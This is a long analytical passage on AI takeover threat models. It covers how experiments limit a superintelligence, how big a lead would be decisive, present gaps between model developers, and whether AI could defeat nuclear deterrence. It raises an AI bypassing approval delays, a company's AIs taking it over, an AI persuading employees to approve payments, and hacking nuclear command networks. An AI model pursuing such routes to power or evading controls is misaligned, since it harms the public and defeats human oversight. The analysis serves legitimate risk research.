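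Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeover. Intelligence gives little advantage if the remaining problems are easy, as in the first scenario, and a large one if they are hard, but mainly because the ordinary agent then wastes so much time. Between the first and second scenarios, the ordinary agent's time rises from 22 to 97.8 units, while the superintelligent agent's hardly changes. A large advantage therefore doesn't imply rapid progress in absolute terms. This is a good argument against a takeover within days that depends on new physical technology. It is less reassuring about a slower contest, because an AI that makes discoveries nine times as fast as its human rivals could get far ahead of them if nobody stops it for a few years.

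In the simulation, ten hypotheses that lead to many others require authorization. Getting approval takes 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital scenario and 5 times as long in the physical one. In the digital scenario, the delays make the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that such delays slow the more intelligent agent disproportionately. But they add more time for the ordinary agent, 56 units compared with 41 for the superintelligent agent. The superintelligent agent also finishes sooner with the delays than the ordinary agent does without them. The simulated agents cannot bypass approval, whereas a real AI might first look for a way to do so.

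### Could an AI avoid the wait?

Luuk assumes that every test takes the same time whoever runs it, and calls this the model's strongest structural commitment. Luuk argues that an AI that invented a faster test would have to test the new method too, but concedes that later experiments could then be much quicker. Suppose an instrument takes as long to develop as ten ordinary tests and halves the time of every later test. Using it recovers the development time after 20 tests. Developing it would therefore save no time for an AI that was nine tests from its goal, but would save a lot in a research programme with thousands of tests to run.

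The simulated agents also run their tests one at a time, but an AI with many copies and enough equipment could run them side by side. Suppose again that one hypothesis in twenty is productive. If 15 ordinary agents each independently choose and test one hypothesis, the chance that at least one hypothesis is productive is 1 − 0.855<sup>15</sup>, or about 90.5%. The superintelligent agent has the same chance with a single test, so enough laboratories can make up for mediocre judgement.

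Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry laboratory that handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would have taken nearly a year. Luuk replies that parallel tests increase the number of results without making any one result arrive sooner. A thousand three-month experiments run in parallel still take three months, and if four discoveries each need such an experiment and each depends on the one before, they take a year. Large-scale experiments also need buildings, materials and permission, which an AI would have to obtain first.

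Choosing experiments well reduces the number an AI has to run. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed laboratories in which an algorithm picks each experiment and robots carry it out. By the median estimate, the algorithms needed one-sixth as many experiments as the comparison method to reach the same result. In one simulated search for ways to make palladium films, 100 experiments picked by an algorithm did as well as 10,000 random ones. But studies usually compared the algorithms with random choices and rarely with human experts, so the saving over a good scientist may be much smaller.

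Simulation could replace some tests. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects good simulations to rule out many candidates before anyone builds them (*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, 2026). But he notes that simulations rely on measurements to show where their results can be trusted. Anissimov thought that once an AI had verified part of a model, it could run that part at millions of times real speed. Simulation works best in fields where people already understand the physics well. Engineers can test a new bridge on a computer because they know how steel behaves, but nobody can yet simulate a whole human body accurately enough to replace a drug trial.

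An AI might also need no new discoveries. Luuk accepts that if existing knowledge is enough to cause a catastrophe, experiments no longer slow the AI down, and the question becomes how quickly it can gain control of the necessary equipment. It might also act on a theory before anyone had confirmed it. Luuk argues that ideas reached by reasoning become knowledge only after a test, and gives the Higgs boson as an example: physicists predicted it in 1964 and detected it in 2012. But people can use an idea without complete proof. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested the complete weapon, because the physicists were confident that the design would work. (Their confidence rested on years of laboratory measurements, so this example supports Kelly as well.)

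### How many years of progress in one year?

*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much the physical world would slow a fast mind down. Cotra takes the average pace of progress over the past 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028, AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

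On what Cotra calls the classic fast-takeoff view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology changes little, then takes only months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow-takeoff view, AI can improve that much only after robots have also taken over the physical work of producing it, such as making chips. The world would still become unrecognisable within years, but people would see physical signs of the change before AI could do all of a scientist's work. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will make research only modestly faster or just prevent it from slowing down.

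Several forecasts fall between these extremes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, ten times the usual pace. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, predicts roughly the same speedup for biology and medicine, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The three-year biomedical project and the project that is 90% thinking were also ten times as fast in the best case. But these figures all depend on assumptions about how much work can be sped up, so their agreement is only weak evidence that ten is right.

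In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey thought AI would increase the rate of discovery in their field. All the respondents were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, and expecting an increase is consistent with either a 10% rise or a tenfold one.

Cotra thinks much of the disagreement about whether the first country to develop such AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage comes from different estimates of how fast the AI would advance technology. If it made ten years of progress per calendar year, six months of research would produce five years' worth of new technology, and if it made 400, they would produce two centuries' worth. Depending on the rate, the country could end up with somewhat better weapons or with weapons that nobody else understands.

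### Why software and finance are different

In some fields, the test is a computation. An AI looking for a flaw in a program can run a copy, try an input and see the result within seconds. It can repeat this on thousands of machines without waiting for a specimen to arrive or a cell to divide. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics, where checking an answer often costs almost nothing, and biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

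Mathematics shows how fast such a field can move. DeBardeleben describes a public table of the largest known networks with certain properties. Between January and 7 October 2026, people replaced its records 192 times, in 80 of its 126 entries. The increase in new records coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted methods, though he does not claim that AI caused it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Mathematicians now need time to review and absorb the manuscripts. An AI that has found a way into a computer system doesn't need anyone to review its work, because it can see whether the attack works.

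Digital actions can also take effect at once. Luuk gives the examples of money transfers at machine speed and of someone using login credentials to reconfigure cloud computers. Neither requires a factory. In the digital scenario, the superintelligent agent finishes in about ten tests, so if each takes a minute, it needs about ten minutes. Luuk accepts that experiments provide little protection in such cases, and that safety depends on controlling what the AI can do. (Deliberate delays are one way to do this.)

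Even an AI that acts only through computers may have to wait. A cyberattack that works on a copy of a system may fail on the real one, which may have different settings, and a failed attempt could alert the defenders. An AI can test a trading strategy on old prices in seconds, but it can't know how other traders will respond until they do. Persuading an employee to approve a payment may take days, because the employee reads and answers at human speed.

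Some people argue that every complex system has a flaw that would give an attacker full control, and that a superintelligent AI would find it. Luuk replies that the AI must find the flaw, get the access needed to use it and act before the defenders respond. Whether it could depends on the system. The most worrying case is a network connected to dangerous machinery that people have already built and tested, because an AI that breaks in can use the machinery without repeating the experiments.

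## How long a lead over rivals would be decisive?

An AI that can break into its rivals' networks has an advantage only until they have an AI that can keep it out. The same is true of new weapons. Much therefore depends on how far ahead the leader is when it acts. Estimates of a decisive lead range from a few months to about three years, and some critics doubt that anyone could gain and keep such a lead.

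### From thirty years to a few months

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) puts the chance that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to take over the world at 30% or more, even if progress is as gradual as Christiano expected. Kokotajlo had heard Christiano say that year that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He accepted this forecast, but disagreed with people who took it to mean that no single project could dominate because others would be only slightly behind and could join forces against it.

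Kokotajlo argued from military history that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. In a dogfight against planes 30 years older, the newer planes would be limited only by their ammunition. Kokotajlo also used the Elo system for rating chess players, in which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of around 1910.

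If a 30-year lead was decisive in that era, a 3-year lead should be decisive when technology advances 10 times as fast. At 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so a decisive lead seems plausible.

One reader objected that an army sent back in time would leave its supplies behind. Germany in 1939 did not have enough fuel or munitions in reserve to conquer western Europe, and the industry of 1910 could not have made up the difference, so the tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo eventually conceded that this might be right. The reader also mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States had an overwhelming technological lead over opponents whose heavier weapons came mostly from the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, but still failed politically. No great power has ever been 30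 years ahead of all the others, so Kokotajlo's figure is a guess based on imagined and colonial wars. If the winner also has to govern what it conquers, 30 years may be too few.

### How could one project get that far ahead?

Kokotajlo argued that the leader wouldn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 published ideas, the leader has another 100 that it keeps to itself, and each of nine rivals has 80 secret ideas of its own. The leader can then use 1,100 ideas and each rival only 1,080, although the rivals together have made over seven times as many secret discoveries.

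But if the nine rivals pooled their secrets, and no secrets overlapped, they would have 1,720 ideas and the leader would be far behind. Kokotajlo expected such a coalition to be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that if a coalition did pull ahead, it might hold the decisive advantage itself.

The leader also has to keep its secrets. Britain passed laws to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and know-how. Kokotajlo thought a single company would leak much less than a whole economy and would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its own bomb. He expected leaks and spying to speed up far less than research would, because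 people and their institutions would be much the same as today. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early on. They live on money from investors or governments and keep using public research but stop contributing to it.

### Why leads shrink when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused the clock-time lead with the ideas lead.

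Suppose every project makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader is three years ahead, so it has 300 ideas that its rivals lack. If everyone speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, the leader still has its 300 extra ideas, but a rival can now make that many discoveries in 0.3 years. A decisive lead of 30 years at the old pace is 3,000 ideas, which is three years' work at the new pace, as Kokotajlo first said. The leader has only a tenth of that, so to be three years ahead after the speed-up, it would need ten times as many ideas that its rivals lack.

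| Discoveries per year | Time a rival needs to make 300 | Time a rival needs to make 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 1,000 | 16 weeks | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 11 days | 16 weeks |

Kokotajlo concluded that if a project is responsible for only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the 20th century.

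However, the leader keeps its lead in time if its acceleration comes entirely from its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Similarly, if the projects keep all their discoveries secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader then gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time.

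A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Think of the ideas as milestones along a road, with the leader 300 ahead. When it reaches a certain milestone, its pace rises from 100 ideas a year to 1,000. A share *h* of this increase comes from its own secret discoveries, so the rival gets that part only on reaching the same milestone. The rest comes from public research, so the rival gets it at once. The rival's pace is therefore 1,000 − 900*h* ideas a year, and it reaches the milestone after

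300 ÷ (1,000 − 900*h*) years.

From then on, both make 1,000 discoveries a year and the gap between them stays constant:

| Share of the speed-up that is the leader's own | Final ideas lead | Final clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 330 | 4 months |
| 30% | 411 | 5 months |
| 50% | 545 | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 1,579 | 19 months |
| 100% | 3,000 | 3 years |

A leader gets the 3,000 ideas it needs only if it produces the whole speed-up itself. Even if it produces 90% of the speed-up, it gets little more than half of those ideas.

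The calculation assumes that the rival eventually makes every discovery the leader has made. If it misses some, the leader's private stock can grow much larger. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. If nobody else ever finds what such a company keeps secret, and the world makes 1,000 discoveries a year, the company adds 300 a year to its stock and needs nine years to find the missing 2,700. At 10,000 discoveries a year, it needs only 11 months. So a 30% share could be enough if discoveries come very fast and rivals don't make the same ones, though they often do when they are working on the same problems.

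Counting ideas is also a crude way to measure power. One good idea about missile guidance may matter more than a thousand about advertising, and if the easiest discoveries come first, later ones may each take more work. When a reader suggested that a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time, Kokotajlo agreed that this would probably be a better model. He said it would be "super cool" to find data showing that as the output of ideas rose, the lead a country needed, in years, fell in proportion. Without such data, nobody knows whether 3,000 ideas, or any other fixed number, would be decisive in every period. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because spying would not speed up as much as research. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

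### One project or a whole economy?

Long before Kokotajlo wrote, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether a single project could produce most of its own progress. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange, which began in 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success.

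Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. A few years later the team lost most of its funding and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

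Hanson also said that the gap between competitors widens when past success makes further success easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when competitors buy from one another, share technical standards or can see what the others are doing. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas the inventors of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

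Yudkowsky accepted the list and added *recursivity*, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought this explained much of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A computer mouse makes an engineer slightly quicker at some tasks, but an AI that is better at AI research can start work on its successor the same day. Hanson replied that he didn't see why past success should help AIs more than it helps teams of people with tools.

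AI companies now have the kind of feedback Engelbart lacked, since their models do a growing part of the research. But they work under most of the conditions that Hanson expected to narrow gaps. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, hire one another's staff and build on the same published methods. If every leading company has a comparable model, the feedback speeds them all up and does little to widen the gaps between them. One company would pull ahead if it kept a much better model to itself for long enough.

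A country can do more of its own research than a company, because it may contain several AI developers as well as universities, chip designers and arms manufacturers. Christiano conceded that a major world power might well pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a smaller entity such as a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government without fighting a war, through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced technology, "and maybe some skullduggery". The company's own AIs would probably have taken it over first. Such a company would need to be far ahead in persuasion or intrigue, but not in weapons.

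### Could a few months be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a short lead would be enough. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but he estimates that the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

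Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years, in line with his longer estimates, would match the 20-to-30-year lead of the Gulf War. A one-year lead would match it only if progress were at least 20 times as fast as before. Aschenbrenner also says that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". For three months to be worth 20 to 30 years of progress, military technology would have to advance 80 to 120 times as fast as before.

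He does not rely entirely on such a pace, though. In those few months, the leader's AI might go from roughly human level to well beyond it, and then shut down other countries' armed forces by hacking, without waiting for factories to build new kinds of weapon. The leader might also threaten its opponents' leaders with small drones or develop new biological weapons. These suggestions are more plausible than a new air force in three months, but the Gulf War is poor evidence for them. The coalition spent months moving its forces into place and more than five weeks bombing before the ground war began. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. (Iraq also had no nuclear weapons with which to deter an attack.)

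Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that reaching any particular level of AI would be decisive. If capability is imagined as a series of levels, an AI at level 30 might give a decisive advantage over rivals at level 15 but very little over rivals at level 29. If so, being first to reach a milestone such as AGI matters much less than the distance to the next competitor. People who want their country to race ahead seem to assume instead that at some level the leader can dominate everyone at the level below.

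Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that a large lead would be hard to gain. If extra computation and data bring smaller and smaller gains, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up. A follower can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation. They grant that more efficient algorithms could favour the leader, especially if each new AI finds better algorithms for the next.

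Theft can close the gap altogether. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and say that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that without much better security, China could steal the key algorithms or the finished models, and might then overtake the United States by being less cautious. The delay after a theft could be much shorter than the Soviet Union's four years, because a stolen model works as soon as the thief has enough suitable chips, while plans for a bomb are useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. The thief would still need the skill to improve the model, and might have fewer chips on which to run copies.

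An intelligence explosion might open a wide gap before rivals could steal the leader's secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it should not reassure anyone else. They acknowledge that none of their arguments is conclusive, since AI might also help companies protect their secrets.

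### How large are the leads now?

The leading developers are very close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report October 2026 scores on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to rate models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models both scored 169, and Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. In the first months of the year, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, which Epoch AI equated to four months. By that measure, Google was about six weeks behind.

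Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a similar gap using a different index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind at launch, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

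These figures may understate the gap. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private tests, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also measures how long ago the leaders were at Kimi's current level, which may be shorter than the time Kimi will need to reach theirs. If the leaders currently improve twice as fast as their followers, the followers will need six months to match three months of the leaders' progress.

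If a lead must equal at least 30 years of progress at the old pace to be decisive, a three-month lead would be enough only if technology advanced 120 times as fast as before. At ten times the old pace, which several forecasts expect once AI can replace human researchers, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Armies have often fought opponents whose equipment was two or three years newer, and have sometimes won. So for physical weapons, present gaps look far too small to be decisive unless they widen a great deal or technology advances much faster than most forecasters expect.

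Hacking doesn't have to wait for new factories, and open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compares models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). By October, the best closed models had scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, had put two earlier open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap in general ability rose from three months to four. So the gaps have not clearly grown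 or shrunk as AI development has sped up.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows what a developer can do with a few months' lead in cyber capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Anthropic's researchers judged that GLM-5.3 was similarly capable, though it scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. An attacker with Anthropic's lead would have had about five months in which few others could find the same flaws. That is long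 enough to do enormous damage, but controlling the world would also require keeping hold of the compromised systems after their owners noticed and fought back.

A lead in models also differs from a lead in military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which AI cannot quickly produce while robotics advances slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attributes a similar strategy to China, which could let its models fall one or two years behind those of the United States while putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. The gap Raschka measured is only three months, much shorter than the delay this strategy allows for.

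## Could a faster side overcome states with nuclear weapons?

A lead large enough to defeat any army might still not be decisive, because several of the states that would have to submit have nuclear weapons. Their security depends on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. To control the world, an attacker must remove that ability or dominate these states without ever provoking them into using it.

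In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave reasons to doubt that AI could enable a faster side to overcome a nuclear-armed state. They argue that contests between nuclear-armed states depend less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to take the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force Russia to give way on anything its leaders consider vital.

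A few surviving weapons are enough to deter, so an attacker has to be almost perfect. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear missiles, and the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one, either before or after launch:

| Chance of stopping each missile | Missiles that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
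| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

In reality, an attacker's failures would come in groups, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads and losing track of it would mean losing track of all of them.

Strategists disagree about whether a first strike must destroy every enemy nuclear weapon to be worthwhile. Most academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. How much damage a leader would accept is a political question that can't be settled by better technology.

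### What AI might change

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely and distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But a navy would need far more sensors, spread over tens of millions of square miles of ocean, including waters the other side controls. The defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years. A faster AI would make better use of the sensors available, but the main limit is hardware.

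Thinking matters more for finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could work through this backlog and greatly reduce the area to search. The work divides easily, so extra copies would help as much as extra speed. However, the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks or moving the real ones under cloud cover.

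Missile defence needs both quick calculation and a lot of equipment. A land-based missile flies between the United States and Russia or China in less than 30 minutes, at about 20 times the speed of sound, and can release decoys that cost much less than the interceptors sent to hit them. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, though rivals have good reason to hide or falsify the data it would learn from. It could also predict a missile's path, but an interceptor still has to reach the missile. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting. Firing each at a different missile would stop about 24. Winter-Levy writes that the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence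 would not stop weapons that arrive by other routes, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fast thinking could help an attacker most against command networks, which detect attacks and carry orders to the forces. An AI that is good at finding flaws in software might disrupt these networks without building anything. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. A disruption might delay retaliation while the attacker destroyed the weapons. But the American network consists of more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers in other countries lie 700 metres underground. Cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to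 trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### An attack nobody can rehearse

An AI can't safely test an attack on a nuclear command network the way it could test one on ordinary software, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a war. A simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the network, and these networks are among the most secret in the world. No one can practise destroying every submarine, launcher and silo at once, either. A mind running a million times faster than a person could write a much better plan, but it would still lack evidence that the plan would work.

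Lalwani imagines a president being told that an AI knows, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. To act on this, the president would have to trust that the AI had seen through every decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, when the risk was far smaller. Winter-Levy adds that it could not impose its will on Vietnam despite its overwhelming technology.

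Both researchers are less confident about a fast takeoff. They think the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage more quickly than threatened states can adapt. If it does, dangerous "windows of vulnerability" open. A mild version may have occurred between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Even after a sudden breakthrough, the attacker's armed forces would have to test new systems and rewrite their plans, and its leaders would have to decide to act. This argument is good for governments as they are now, but weaker if the attacker is an AI that already controls the weapons, or a ruler who doesn't consult anyone.

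Deterrence could also survive but become more dangerous. A state that fears for its command network may let lower-ranking officers order a launch, and one that fears for its mobile launchers may drive them faster, which makes accidents more likely. Many governments say that a human must stay "in the loop" of any nuclear decision, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means.

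### The case that a lead would defeat deterrence

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a few years or even months could be decisive, probably even against nuclear-armed opponents. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces from within. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99%, as a recent example of superior defences. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would still get through and could destroy three cities.

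Most of these proposals need enormous factories, so they depend on an industrial boom as well as fast thinking. If the leader had only a few months, it would have to rely mainly on hacking, which it could not rehearse. Aschenbrenner also allows for entirely new inventions, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. Nobody can rule out such inventions or estimate how long they would take.

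Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more detailed case based on cost, which doesn't require superintelligence or better robots. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. But if AI cut the price of one state's interceptors to $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, that state could strike first and shoot down the rival's surviving missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is engineering and paperwork.

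Pimpale's own figures for two rocket companies suggest that this would be difficult. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, so even if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of production would also have to fall by 68% to 80%. That could be possible, because production includes some office work and the price of many parts mostly covers engineering and testing. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

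In the longer essay, Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to develop a workable first strike. After a certain point, the time needed for experiments would limit progress, however capable the AI became. The leading developers are now only a few months apart, so the plan would work only if that gap widened and then lasted.

The defender might be slow as well. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If a threat is five years away, new submarines will arrive too late to counter it, but decoys and dispersed launchers might be ready in time. Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different means of retaliation ready so that no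 single breakthrough could defeat them all, but they admit that this could start an arms race.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another on this basis, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps covertly at first, then through open cyberattacks, and by bombing data centres as a last resort. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that rivals threaten to stop the project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

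The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible because the best AI depends on huge, hot data centres that are hard to hide underground, and on fragile supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

Critics doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that it would usually delay a project rather than stop it, since developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much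 as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. Their reply supports MAIM as a way to slow a race, which is useful but much less than the "mutual assured AI malfunction" it is named for.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if AI projects become very hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles will be the only threat left, and that bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. The deterrence that MAIM aims to preserve therefore also makes its last resort hard to use.

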